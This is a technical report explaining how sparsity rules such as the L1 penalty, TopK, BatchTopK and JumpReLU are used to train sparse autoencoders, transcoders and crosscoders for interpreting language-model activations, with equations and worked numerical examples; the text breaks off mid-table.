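# Sparsity penalties and activation functions from sparse autoencoders to transcoders and crosscoders

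## What do sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders have in common?

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders are auxiliary networks that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger neural network, usually a language model, to describe those activations in terms a person can understand. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal computations. All three use a large learned dictionary of directions, of which only a few are active on any one input. Researchers developed the current methods for keeping that number small on sparse autoencoders, then applied them to the two newer designs.

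A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token. Each layer changes that vector twice. First an attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer processes each token's vector on its own. Each sublayer adds its output to the current vector. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that the vector is therefore always the sum of the earlier sublayers' outputs. It is usually called the residual stream. A component "reads" the stream when it takes the vector as input and "writes" to it when it adds something. Inside the MLP, one matrix multiplies the input, a simple nonlinear function acts on each resulting number, and a second matrix turns the result into the output. The numbers between the two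 matrices are the neurons.

Reading an MLP neuron by neuron mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that this can happen in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

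Overlap is tolerable when concepts are rare. Suppose "French" raises a number and "legal text" lowers the same number. If the two seldom occur together, a positive value nearly always means French. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then recovers French from the number, and a ReLU applied to the number with its sign flipped recovers legal text. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) state that as the two concepts become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all the variance of both, while every linear readout loses at least half the variance of each.

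The width of a layer is a poor guide to how many concepts it holds, so researchers look for more directions than there are neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) framed the task as finding a set of directions such that each activation vector is a sum of a few of them. This is an old problem outside neural networks, known as sparse dictionary learning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied sparse dictionary learning to a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 directions.

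Each entry in such a dictionary is a latent, a learned unit with an encoder vector that determines when and how strongly it is active, and one or more decoder vectors that determine what it writes. Dunefsky and colleagues describe a latent in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, whose encoder vector responds most to the tokens "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish. Many papers call latents "features", but the term "latent" leaves open whether the larger network uses the direction. A dictionary's size does not settle that question. Shi and colleagues cite the makers of one large open collection of dictionaries, who warned that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

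### One form, four architectures

Write X for the activations that go in and Y for the activations the dictionary should predict. Every design discussed here computes

z = σ(EX + b)

Ŷ = Dz + c

and training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

‖Y − Ŷ‖² + λ·S(z)

The matrix E is the encoder, with one row per latent, and D is the decoder, with one column per latent. The vectors b and c are constant offsets, which some versions omit. The vector z holds the latents' activations, nearly all of which are zero. Ŷ is the prediction, and the squared term is the reconstruction error. The sparsity rule keeps z sparse through the activation function σ and the penalty S, which is weighted by a coefficient λ. Some rules rely mostly on S, while others omit it. The four rules relevant to this history are the L1 penalty, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

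In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) write sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders as one optimisation problem with different pairs of X and Y. They also note that the common activation functions all either pass a latent's value through unchanged or set it to zero.

A sparse autoencoder is trained to approximate its own input, so Y = X. The input is a vector from one place in the network, often the residual stream after a given layer. Without a sparsity rule, this training would be pointless, because a dictionary with more latents than dimensions can copy its input.

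A per-layer transcoder takes the input of one MLP as X and the output of that MLP as Y. Dunefsky and colleagues stress that it differs from an autoencoder only in its training objective. This difference matters because it lets a transcoder replace the MLP. The direct contribution of a latent in one layer's transcoder to a latent in a later layer's is the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector. The activation depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on the weights, so it describes the connection for every input. With autoencoders placed before and after an MLP, the path between two latents runs through the MLP's neurons, so no such fixed number exists.

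Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic. A concept that enters the residual stream tends to stay there for many layers, and separate autoencoders for each layer have to learn it repeatedly. In the note's hypothetical example, per-layer autoencoders need 13 latents to represent three concepts that persist over a few layers, while an ideal crosscoder would need three. A crosscoder's encoder adds up contributions from all the layers it covers to produce one set of activations, and a separate decoder for each layer then reconstructs that layer. In the general form, X is the activations of several layers joined end to end, and Y = X. A latent counts as the same feature in every layer because it is active on the same tokens, even if the direction it writes drifts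 from one layer to the next. Lindsey and colleagues found that such drift was common. The joined activations can also come from different networks, such as a base model and its chat-tuned version. Crosscoders can therefore be used for model diffing, the comparison of two related models through their internal representations.

The same note mentions early experiments with a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, made it the basis of a method for mapping how a model arrives at an answer. A CLT has a group of latents for each layer. A latent in layer 5 reads the residual stream at layer 5 and writes to the predicted MLP outputs of layer 5 and every later layer. The prediction for layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all groups up to and including that layer:

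ŷ^ℓ = D^(1→ℓ) a^1 + D^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + D^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Here a^1 is the vector of layer-1 latent activations, and D^(1→ℓ) is the decoder from those latents to layer ℓ. The reconstruction errors of all layers go into one loss, so researchers have to train the whole set jointly.

| Architecture | Input X | Target Y | Decoder vectors per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | activations at one place | the same activations | one |
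| Per-layer transcoder | input of one MLP | output of that MLP | one |
| Crosscoder | activations of several layers or models | the same activations | one for each layer or model |
| Cross-layer transcoder | MLP inputs of all layers | MLP outputs of all layers | one for its own layer and one for each later layer |

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Cross-Layer TopK* that autoencoders, transcoders and CLTs differ only in their inputs and outputs. This is nearly right, but a CLT also needs fixed zeros in its matrices so that each latent reads from only one layer and never writes to an earlier one. The number of decoder matrices in a CLT also grows quickly with the number of layers. Qwen3-8B-Base, the model Zhuo and colleagues studied, has 36 layers, so a latent in the first layer has 36 decoder vectors and a latent in the last has one. The full CLT therefore has 666 decoder matrices,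 compared with 36 for a set of per-layer transcoders.

### Sparsity against reconstruction

Researchers judge a dictionary first by two numbers. L0 is the number of latents active on a token, which papers usually report as an average over many tokens. The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, is the share of the target's variance that the reconstruction misses:

FVU = average of ‖Y − Ŷ‖² ÷ average of ‖Y − Ȳ‖²

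where Ȳ is the mean of the target over the data. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the dictionary does no better than always guessing the mean. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, report a "normalized" error with the same kind of baseline.

Lowering the error generally takes more active latents, as a small made-up example shows. Suppose the target on some token is 3d₁ + 2d₂ + d₃, where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are orthogonal decoder vectors of length one, and the mean target is zero. The target's squared length is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. With only the first latent active, the squared error is 4 + 1 = 5, or 36% of the total. With the first two active it is 1, or 7%, and with all three it is zero. If each active latent adds a penalty of 2, the totals for one, two and three latents are 7, 5 and 6, so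 the best solution uses two and drops the third, even though the third is part of the target. With a penalty of 5, the totals are 10, 11 and 15, so a single latent is best.

The gains from extra latents are much smaller than this in a trained dictionary. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of active latents in their CLTs lowered FVU by about 9% of its value, and doubling the dictionary size lowered it by about 11%.

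Dead latents are latents that have stopped activating on any input over a stated window of training. An inactive latent contributes nothing to the output, so it gets little or no signal from the error that could reactivate it. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures, which wasted computation and made reconstruction substantially worse. With countermeasures, only 7% were dead in an autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4. They counted a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, whereas Zhuo and colleagues used about 8.2 million, so dead-latent percentages from different papers are only roughly comparable.

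L0 and FVU are useful for comparing sparsity rules, but a rule that scores better on both may still produce a worse description of the network. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active latent per token, by having an entry for every possible vector, but would explain nothing. At the other extreme, reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions. Tang and colleagues prove that even between these extremes, a dictionary can reach zero error under a simplified version of the loss without recovering any of the true directions. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues in which two types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions that had generated the data.

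### Why the rules might not carry over

The target Y does not appear in σ or S. It enters training only through the squared error, which shapes E and D, while the sparsity rule depends only on the latents and, in some cases, on the length of their decoder vectors. In principle, a rule that works for an autoencoder should therefore work unchanged for a transcoder or a crosscoder. Researchers largely worked on that assumption, and the rest of this report examines how far it held. Transcoders and crosscoders change three things that the autoencoder work could take for granted.

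Unlike an autoencoder, a transcoder has a target that differs from its input. In an autoencoder, a latent that responds to a direction should usually write that same direction back, and part of the standard training recipe depends on this. Gao and colleagues start training with the encoder set to the transpose of the decoder, which is one of their two main measures against dead latents. A transcoder has no equivalent starting point, because its latents read from the MLP's input and write to its output. The direction that a latent for Polish surnames should write may be unrelated to the one it reads.

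Having several decoders per latent also makes it harder to define a latent's size. If the penalty applies only to activations, training can lower it without changing the output by halving a latent's activation and doubling the length of its decoder vector. An autoencoder can prevent this by fixing every decoder vector at length one. But a crosscoder latent may write strongly to one layer, faintly to the next and not at all to a third, and those differences are part of what researchers want to learn. The penalty therefore needs a rule for combining the separate lengths into one size. TopK has no penalty, but in a CLT it needs the same kind of rule to rank latents against each other.

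Finally, a CLT spreads one limit on active latents over many layers. Separate dictionaries for each layer can have their own sparsity settings, but the layers of a CLT share a loss, and a latent in layer 3 can reduce the number of latents needed in layer 20 by writing there directly. Some layers are also harder to reconstruct than others. When Zhuo and colleagues gave each of the 36 layers ten active latents, FVU rose from roughly 5–12% in the first few layers to more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. The same total L0 of 360 could instead go mostly to the middle layers, but a rule designed for a single layer doesn't specify how to divide it.

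## Why did TopK and BatchTopK replace the L1 penalty in sparse autoencoders?

For *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023, Anthropic trained an autoencoder that became the usual baseline for later sparsity rules. It combines a ReLU with an L1 penalty:

z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

Here x is the activation vector, m is the number of latents, and every decoder vector has length one.

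Researchers want to limit L0, the number of active latents, but gradient descent can't minimize it directly because its slope is zero almost everywhere. For example, lowering an activation from 2 to 1.9 leaves the count unchanged. The L1 penalty has a slope of λ at every positive activation, so it pushes all active latents down at the same rate. Latents that improve the reconstruction by less than the penalty they add end up at zero.

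### Shrinkage

The same push also acts on latents that should stay active. Suppose a token contains one concept with strength g, and a latent with the right decoder direction represents it with activation a. The loss is

(g − a)² + λa

and setting the derivative to zero gives

a = g − λ/2

as long as g is above λ/2. Below that, the best activation is zero. With λ = 1, a concept of strength 10 gets an activation of 9.5, a concept of strength 1 gets 0.5, and a concept of strength 0.4 disappears. The shortfall is the same at every strength, so weak concepts lose the largest share. Longer training doesn't help, because g − λ/2 is the optimum of the loss. This is shrinkage, and statisticians knew it long before from the lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients.

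Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing feature suppression in SAEs*, derived this result and then looked for the effect in Pythia-70M, a small open language model with six layers. The autoencoders' reconstructions were on average only 84% to 89% as long as the original vectors in the first five layers, but above 99% in the last. They then gave each latent a scaling factor and retrained the decoder without the penalty, keeping the encoder fixed so that the same latents stayed active on the same tokens. This cut the squared error by about 9% and removed 24% of the damage to the language model's predictions caused by replacing the original activations with reconstructions. The scaling factors alone cut the error by 6% and removed 16% of the damage.

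The one-latent formula is incomplete because it ignores interference between latents, which a real dictionary always has. It implies that the shortfall does not depend on how often a latent is active, but Wright and Sharkey found that frequently active latents needed larger corrections.

Shrinkage makes λ awkward to set, because λ controls both which latents are active and how accurate their activations are. Raising λ to remove weak latents makes the strong ones less accurate. Gao and colleagues found that training with a small λ and then discarding the weakest activations was sometimes better than reaching the same L0 with a larger λ. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) separated these two functions in the encoder of their Gated sparse autoencoder, where one part determines which latents are active and another estimates how active they are.

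### Two ways to close the decoder loophole

Without a safeguard, training can also lower the L1 penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to match. A latent with activation 4 and a decoder vector of length 1 has a penalty of 4λ. Shrinking the activation to 0.04 and lengthening the vector to 100 leaves the output unchanged but reduces the penalty to 0.04λ.

The 2023 autoencoder prevented this by keeping every decoder vector at length one. Rescaling the vectors after each training step achieves this, but Adam, the optimiser that sets the size of each step from past gradients, then tracks changes that the rescaling undoes. Before each step, Anthropic removed the part of the gradient that would change a vector's length, which reduced the loss slightly.

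Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a second repair. The decoder vectors can have any length, and the penalty includes that length:

S(z) = z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + … + z_m‖d_m‖

where d_i is the decoder vector of latent i. In the example above, 4 × 1 and 0.04 × 100 both give 4, so the trick no longer saves anything. The penalty now applies to the length of the vector that a latent adds to the output. Anthropic's team believed that this was the most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*, although they had not tested every part of the new recipe separately.

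With one decoder per latent, both repairs allow the same set of autoencoders, because after training, dividing each decoder vector by its length and multiplying the latent's encoder weights and bias by that length leaves every prediction unchanged. The repairs differ only in the path training takes. The choice between them matters more when a latent has several decoders, because the separate lengths carry information and only the second repair leaves them free.

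Neither repair removes shrinkage. In the one-latent derivation, z‖d‖ replaces a, and Anthropic still listed shrinkage as a problem to work on. The same update shows that λ controls L0 only loosely. With λ = 5 and 131,072 latents, autoencoders had 39 active latents per token on the MLP of a one-layer model, 70 on an MLP in a four-layer model, and 33 on the four-layer model's residual stream. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed both terms of the training loss, the squared error and the L1 penalty, by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

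### TopK

TopK sets L0 directly. Gao and colleagues took it from the k-sparse autoencoder that Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013. On each token, the encoder computes a value for every latent, known as its pre-activation. The activation function keeps the k largest values and sets all the others to zero. The decoder then forms its prediction in the usual way, and the main training loss is just the squared error:

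z = TopK(E(x − c))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

No penalty is needed because the limit is part of the activation function. A dictionary with k = 32 can't use thousands of latents to copy its input, whatever its weights are. Nothing in the loss rewards a smaller activation, so in the one-latent example the optimum is a = g. The decoder loophole also disappears, since there is no penalty to avoid. Gao and colleagues still held the decoder vectors at length one because doing so slightly reduced the error.

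TopK creates a new source of dead latents, because a latent that never reaches the top k gets no gradient from the squared error. Anthropic had a similar problem with its 2023 autoencoder and dealt with it by resampling. At four points in training, it found the latents that had been inactive for the previous 12,500 steps and reset each one to point towards an input that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. This recovered useful latents but caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge.

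Gao and colleagues used an auxiliary loss that acts continuously. The autoencoder first computes its ordinary error, e = x − x̂. It then takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses only those to predict e. If ê is that prediction, the full loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α usually 1/32. A dead latent that points roughly towards something the active latents missed now gets a gradient. It can improve on that part of the error until its pre-activation is large enough to enter the top k, at which point it is an ordinary latent again. The extra term added about 10% to the cost of training. Together with an encoder that started as the transpose of the decoder, it removed most dead latents.

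Dead latents don't explain why TopK beat the L1 penalty. The ReLU autoencoders that Gao and colleagues trained for comparison had about as few dead latents as the TopK autoencoders, or fewer, thanks to resampling or gradually increasing the L1 coefficient λ.

### What TopK improved

On GPT-2 small with 32,768 latents, Gao and colleagues found that TopK had lower reconstruction error than the ReLU autoencoder at the same L0, and about the same error as the Gated one. At an L0 of 128, its advantage over ReLU grew with the size of the dictionary. TopK's advantage was even larger when they substituted the reconstructions into the language model and measured its predictions. They also collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on topics such as sentiment and language, and found that the best single TopK latent generally predicted the answers better than the best single ReLU latent.

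Gao and colleagues compared TopK and ReLU autoencoders of the same size and similar L0, using short token patterns with wildcards to describe automatically when each latent is active. Recall, the share of a latent's active tokens that the patterns matched, was more than 1.5 times as high with TopK. Precision, the share of matched tokens on which the latent was active, fell by less than 10%. The researchers took this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer stray activations, since TopK removes small values that an L1 autoencoder would let through.

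Removing shrinkage accounts for only part of TopK's advantage over ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues tested this by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then adjusting only the sizes of the activations to minimise the error. In ReLU autoencoders, the best activations were larger on average than the ones the encoder had produced, as the theory predicts. TopK autoencoders showed no such bias. Because the adjustment didn't close the whole gap, the ReLU autoencoders must also have learned worse decoder directions or chosen worse latents, which changing the activation sizes can't correct.

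Anthropic's researchers had earlier tried a tanh penalty, which levels off as an activation grows. It improved sparsity and reconstruction, but they abandoned it because the latents were harder to interpret. That gave them reason to be careful, so they ran their own comparison of TopK, Gated and L1 autoencoders, and confirmed that TopK and Gated had clearly lower error. They then scored 100 latents by hand without knowing which autoencoder each came from, and found no discernible difference in consistency or complexity. The scorers did not see the weakest activations, because their pattern would have revealed the activation rule, so the test leaves out the range in which the rules differ most.

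TopK also produced more latents that are active on a large share of tokens. In Anthropic's run with k = 20, 54 latents were active on more than 1% of tokens, compared with 13 in an L1 run whose L0 was almost twice as high. With k = 100, dozens were active on more than 10% of tokens, and most of those seemed uninterpretable. The researchers concluded that TopK works best with a small k, which its lower error makes practical.

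A fixed k gives a full stop and a dense legal phrase the same number of latents, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not ideal. They would have preferred to limit the average L0 and let the number of latents vary by token. The autoencoders also adapted to the value of k used in training. Keeping a few more latents than k after training lowered reconstruction error slightly, but keeping many more raised it substantially. Adding a second loss term, computed with four times as many latents, fixed this but made the result at the original k slightly worse.

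### BatchTopK

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes TopK's limit of k active latents per token to an average of k across a batch. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK pools the values of all latents on all tokens, keeps the n × k largest and sets the rest to zero. A token with many strong latents can therefore keep more of them than a token with few. The training loss is the squared error plus the same auxiliary loss for dead latents that TopK uses.

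Pooling makes a token's latents depend on which other tokens are in the batch. That is acceptable in training, but it would be a serious flaw in a tool for explaining a model, because the explanation of a sentence would change with the sentences processed alongside it. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the selection with a threshold. They run a number of batches, record the smallest activation that survives in each one, and average those values:

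θ = average over batches of (smallest positive activation in the batch)

From then on, a latent is active if its value exceeds θ, whatever else is in the batch. This rule has the form of JumpReLU with one threshold shared by all latents. JumpReLU is an activation function that zeroes values below a threshold and leaves larger ones unchanged. Since θ is an estimate, the average L0 on new text is only approximately k.

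Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with k set to 16, 32 and 64. It reconstructed both models' activations better than TopK and degraded their predictions less. With BatchTopK, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were start-of-text markers, which carry little information but would still get k latents under TopK.

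The comparison with JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a threshold for each latent during training, was closer. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error and did less damage to the model's predictions at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error throughout but did less damage to predictions only at k = 16. Its practical advantage is that the researcher chooses k in advance, while a JumpReLU autoencoder usually takes several training runs to reach a desired L0. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret BatchTopK latents, but expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the two rules are similar.

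### The three rules on the same two tokens

Suppose a dictionary has six latents whose decoder vectors are orthogonal and have length one. Token A contains four concepts, with strengths 6, 4, 3 and 1. Token B contains two, with strengths 1 and 5. With λ = 4 for the L1 penalty and k = 2 for TopK and BatchTopK, each rule leaves four latents active across the two tokens.

| Rule | Token A | Token B | Squared error, A + B |
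|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 6, 4, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 5 | |
| L1, λ = 4 | 4, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 | 13 + 5 = 18 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 6, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 5 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 6, 4, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The L1 penalty lowers every activation by λ/2 = 2 and sets any that would fall below zero to zero. It keeps the same four latents as BatchTopK, but each is too small by 2 and adds 4 to the squared error, so shrinkage accounts for the whole difference in error of 16. TopK has no shrinkage, but it must keep two latents per token, so it keeps a concept of strength 1 on token B and drops one of strength 3 on token A. BatchTopK can keep three latents on token A and one on token B, as an L1 autoencoder can.

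The latents a token keeps during training depend on the other tokens in its batch. If token A is paired with a token C that contains concepts of strength 8, 7 and 4.5, the four largest values are 8, 7, 6 and 4.5, so token A keeps only its strongest latent. The smallest surviving value was 3 in the first batch and is 4.5 in this one, and the threshold is their average, 3.75. When this threshold is applied to each token separately after training, token A has two active latents, at 6 and 4, and token B has one. A batch of two tokens exaggerates this effect. Bussmann and colleagues trained with batches of 4,096, where any one other token should matter far less.

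The L1 penalty does less harm in this example than in real training. With orthogonal decoder vectors, restoring the activations to their true size could match BatchTopK exactly. In a real dictionary the vectors overlap, and the choice between the L1 penalty and BatchTopK also affects which directions the autoencoder learns.

### One family of rules

TopK and BatchTopK were first justified mainly by their results. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, showed that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK are all answers to the same optimisation problem with different definitions of sparsity. The problem is to start from a vector u of pre-activations and find a vector v that stays close to u but has a low sparsity cost R:

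minimise ½‖v − u‖² + λR(v), with no negative entries in v

The function that maps u to the best v is called the proximal operator of λR. It comes from a standard method for sparse coding, which alternates between a step that reduces the reconstruction error and a proximal step that enforces sparsity. Starting this method from zero, taking a single step and replacing that step's fixed matrix with a learned one gives the encoder of a sparse autoencoder.

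The three cases are easy to check for a single latent with a positive pre-activation u.

- If R is the L1 norm, the cost is ½(v − u)² + λv. The minimum is at v = u − λ, or at zero if u is below λ. This is a ReLU with its input shifted down by λ. (The shift was λ/2 earlier because that loss had no factor of ½.)
- If R is the number of active latents, keeping the latent costs λ at any positive size, so the best size to keep is v = u. Dropping it costs ½u². Keeping it is cheaper when u is above √(2λ), which gives a JumpReLU with that threshold.
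- If R forbids more than k active latents and is otherwise free, the best choice is to keep the k largest values unchanged. This is TopK.

Shrinkage therefore occurs because the L1 penalty grows with activation size. A penalty on the number of active latents is the same whether a latent's activation is 2 or 20, so shrinking the activation doesn't reduce the penalty. The result also shows how TopK and JumpReLU are related. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents on each token, whatever cut-off that requires, while JumpReLU keeps every latent above a fixed cut-off. Zhu and colleagues do not discuss BatchTopK, but the same reasoning covers it if the limit applies to the whole batch. Replacing the selection with a threshold θ after training then amounts to replacing the limit with a fixed penalty of ½θ² per active latent.

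The result is weaker as an explanation of why TopK performs better. Zhu and colleagues treat the standard ReLU as the case in which λ is close to zero, and attribute the success of JumpReLU and TopK to their stronger enforcement of sparsity. But a ReLU autoencoder's learned bias can supply the downward shift by itself, and its training loss includes the L1 term. A formula for a single encoding step also doesn't show which directions a dictionary will learn over billions of tokens. This matters because Gao and colleagues found that much of the performance gap remained after they corrected the activation sizes.

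All three rules also exclude negative activations, so a contrast such as male versus female needs two latents. Zhu and colleagues removed that restriction in AbsTopK, which keeps the k values furthest from zero, positive or negative. In their tests on four language models, AbsTopK usually reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU. The comparison with JumpReLU is less informative than the one with TopK because they varied JumpReLU's sparsity by setting its threshold by hand.

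### Current practice

Comparisons from 2024 displaced the L1 penalty, and few researchers still treat it as the main baseline for autoencoders. Zhu and colleagues, for example, compared their rule with TopK and JumpReLU but did not test an L1 autoencoder. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, a 2026 study, used TopK autoencoders for its language-model experiments. Two training runs with different random starting points can learn noticeably different latents, a problem that none of the sparsity rules was designed to solve. To address it, the study added a small penalty on the squared weights, which increased the share of latents that three runs had in common and roughly doubled the success rate of using latents to steer the model's output.

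No single method has replaced the L1 penalty. TopK and BatchTopK suit researchers who want to choose L0 in advance, and learned thresholds are the main alternative. Anthropic moved to learned thresholds. In a later note on their training methods, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues describe giving each latent its own threshold in both sparse autoencoders and crosscoders.

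## How is a JumpReLU threshold trained, and why are there several recipes?

A BatchTopK autoencoder gets its threshold after training, and all its latents share it. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each latent during training. If latent i has pre-activation u_i and threshold θ_i, its activation is

z_i = u_i if u_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise

The name JumpReLU comes from a 2019 proposal for defending neural networks against inputs designed to fool them. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) applied the function to sparse autoencoders because it separates the choice of active latents from the size of their activations. With a threshold of 1, a stray pre-activation of 0.8 becomes 0 and a pre-activation of 5 stays 5. A ReLU can remove the stray value only by lowering the bias, and lowering it by 1 would also reduce the 5 to 4.

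### Why the threshold has no usable gradient

Suppose a latent has a pre-activation of 1.5 and a threshold of 1. As the threshold rises, the activation stays at 1.5 until the threshold passes 1.5, then jumps to 0. The activation's slope with respect to the threshold is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. L0 has the same problem, since the number of active latents changes only at the jump.

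The average loss over many tokens does have a slope. Raising the threshold from 1 to 1.01 switches the latent off on every token whose pre-activation lies between those values. If that is one token in 1,000, the average L0 falls by 0.001, and the average error changes by whatever those tokens gain or lose. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived the slope for a loss of squared error plus λ·L0:

slope of the average loss = p(θ) × (G − λ)

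Here p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, and G is the average increase in squared error when a latent with activation θ switches off. If G is smaller than λ, keeping the latent on adds more to the sparsity penalty than it removes from the squared error on average, so training raises the threshold.

When the decoder vector has length one and no other active latent overlaps with it, G is θ², so the threshold settles at √λ. With λ = 4, the threshold is 2. The earlier result was √(2λ) because that loss included a factor of ½.

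Overlap changes this because another concept can raise a latent's pre-activation on tokens that don't contain the latent's own concept. Switching off this false activation lowers the error by θ². If a quarter of the activations near the threshold are false, G is ¾θ² − ¼θ² = ½θ², and the threshold settles at about 2.8 instead of 2. Latents with more interference therefore need higher thresholds, which a single shared threshold can't provide.

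### The straight-through estimator

Training has to estimate this slope from one batch at a time. A straight-through estimator uses the true step function to compute activations, but an invented slope to compute gradients. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced each jump with a narrow ramp, centred on the threshold, whose width ε is called the bandwidth. When u_i is within ε/2 of θ_i, the invented slopes with respect to θ_i are

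- −θ_i/ε for the activation z_i
- −1/ε for the latent's contribution to L0

Both slopes are zero outside that window. The activation falls by θ_i at the jump and the count falls by 1, so the slopes inside the window spread each fall over a width of ε.

A training step has four stages:

1. Compute the activations and the loss with the true JumpReLU.
2. For each latent, find the tokens whose pre-activations lie within ε/2 of its threshold.
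3. On those tokens, use the invented slopes to calculate how the error and the penalty would change with the threshold.
4. Average the results over the whole batch and pass them to the optimiser.

As an example, take θ = 1, ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.4. In a batch of 1,000 tokens, 20 have pre-activations between 0.9 and 1.1, half of them on each side of the threshold. Just above it, the latent is active and leaves no error, so the estimate of G is about 0. Just below it, the latent is off and leaves an error of about 1, and the estimate is about 2. The average is 1, which matches θ². The estimated slope is

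20 ÷ (1,000 × 0.2) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06

Since the slope is positive, the optimiser lowers the threshold.

The other 980 tokens have no effect on this threshold, so the bandwidth matters. A narrow window gives a noisy estimate because it contains few tokens, but widening it brings in tokens too far from the threshold to show what happens there. The exact shape of the ramp matters little, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues got similar results with several shapes.

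### The original recipe

The original recipe minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·L0

and uses the invented slopes only for the thresholds. The L0 term gives the encoder and decoder no gradient, so they train only to reduce the error, as they do under TopK. In an online comment, Rajamanoharan wrote that adding invented slopes for the other parameters had worked less well.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues scaled the data to a mean squared length of 1 and set both the bandwidth and the initial thresholds to 0.001. They trained the logarithm of each threshold to keep the threshold positive, and raised λ from zero over the first 10,000 steps.

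Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with Gated and TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents at three layers and three sites in each layer. At the same L0, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than Gated autoencoders and at least as well as TopK. It had few dead latents without an auxiliary loss or resampling, and it didn't require sorting latents. Five people rated 405 latents and found the three types about equally interpretable. The researchers called JumpReLU a mild improvement. One drawback was that JumpReLU and TopK both had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated autoencoders did, although these made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

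This recipe is still in use. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the linear L0 penalty and the same kind of estimator to train autoencoders on Qwen3 models.

### Anthropic's tanh penalty and pre-activation loss

Anthropic published a different recipe in January 2025. Its loss has three terms:

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ_S·Σ tanh(c·z_i‖d_i‖) + λ_P·Σ ReLU(θ_i − u_i)‖d_i‖

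The sums run over all latents, and d_i is the decoder vector of latent i. The constants are c = 4, λ_P = 3 × 10⁻⁶ and a bandwidth of 2, with a final λ_S of about 10 to 20.

The second term is the tanh penalty, which depends on z‖d‖ like the decoder-weighted L1 penalty. Each cell below shows a penalty without its coefficient, then the slope of that penalty with respect to z‖d‖.

| z‖d‖ | L1 | tanh, c = 4 | L0 |
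|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1, slope 1 | 0.38, slope 3.42 | 1, slope 0 |
| 1 | 1, slope 1 | 0.999, slope 0.005 | 1, slope 0 |

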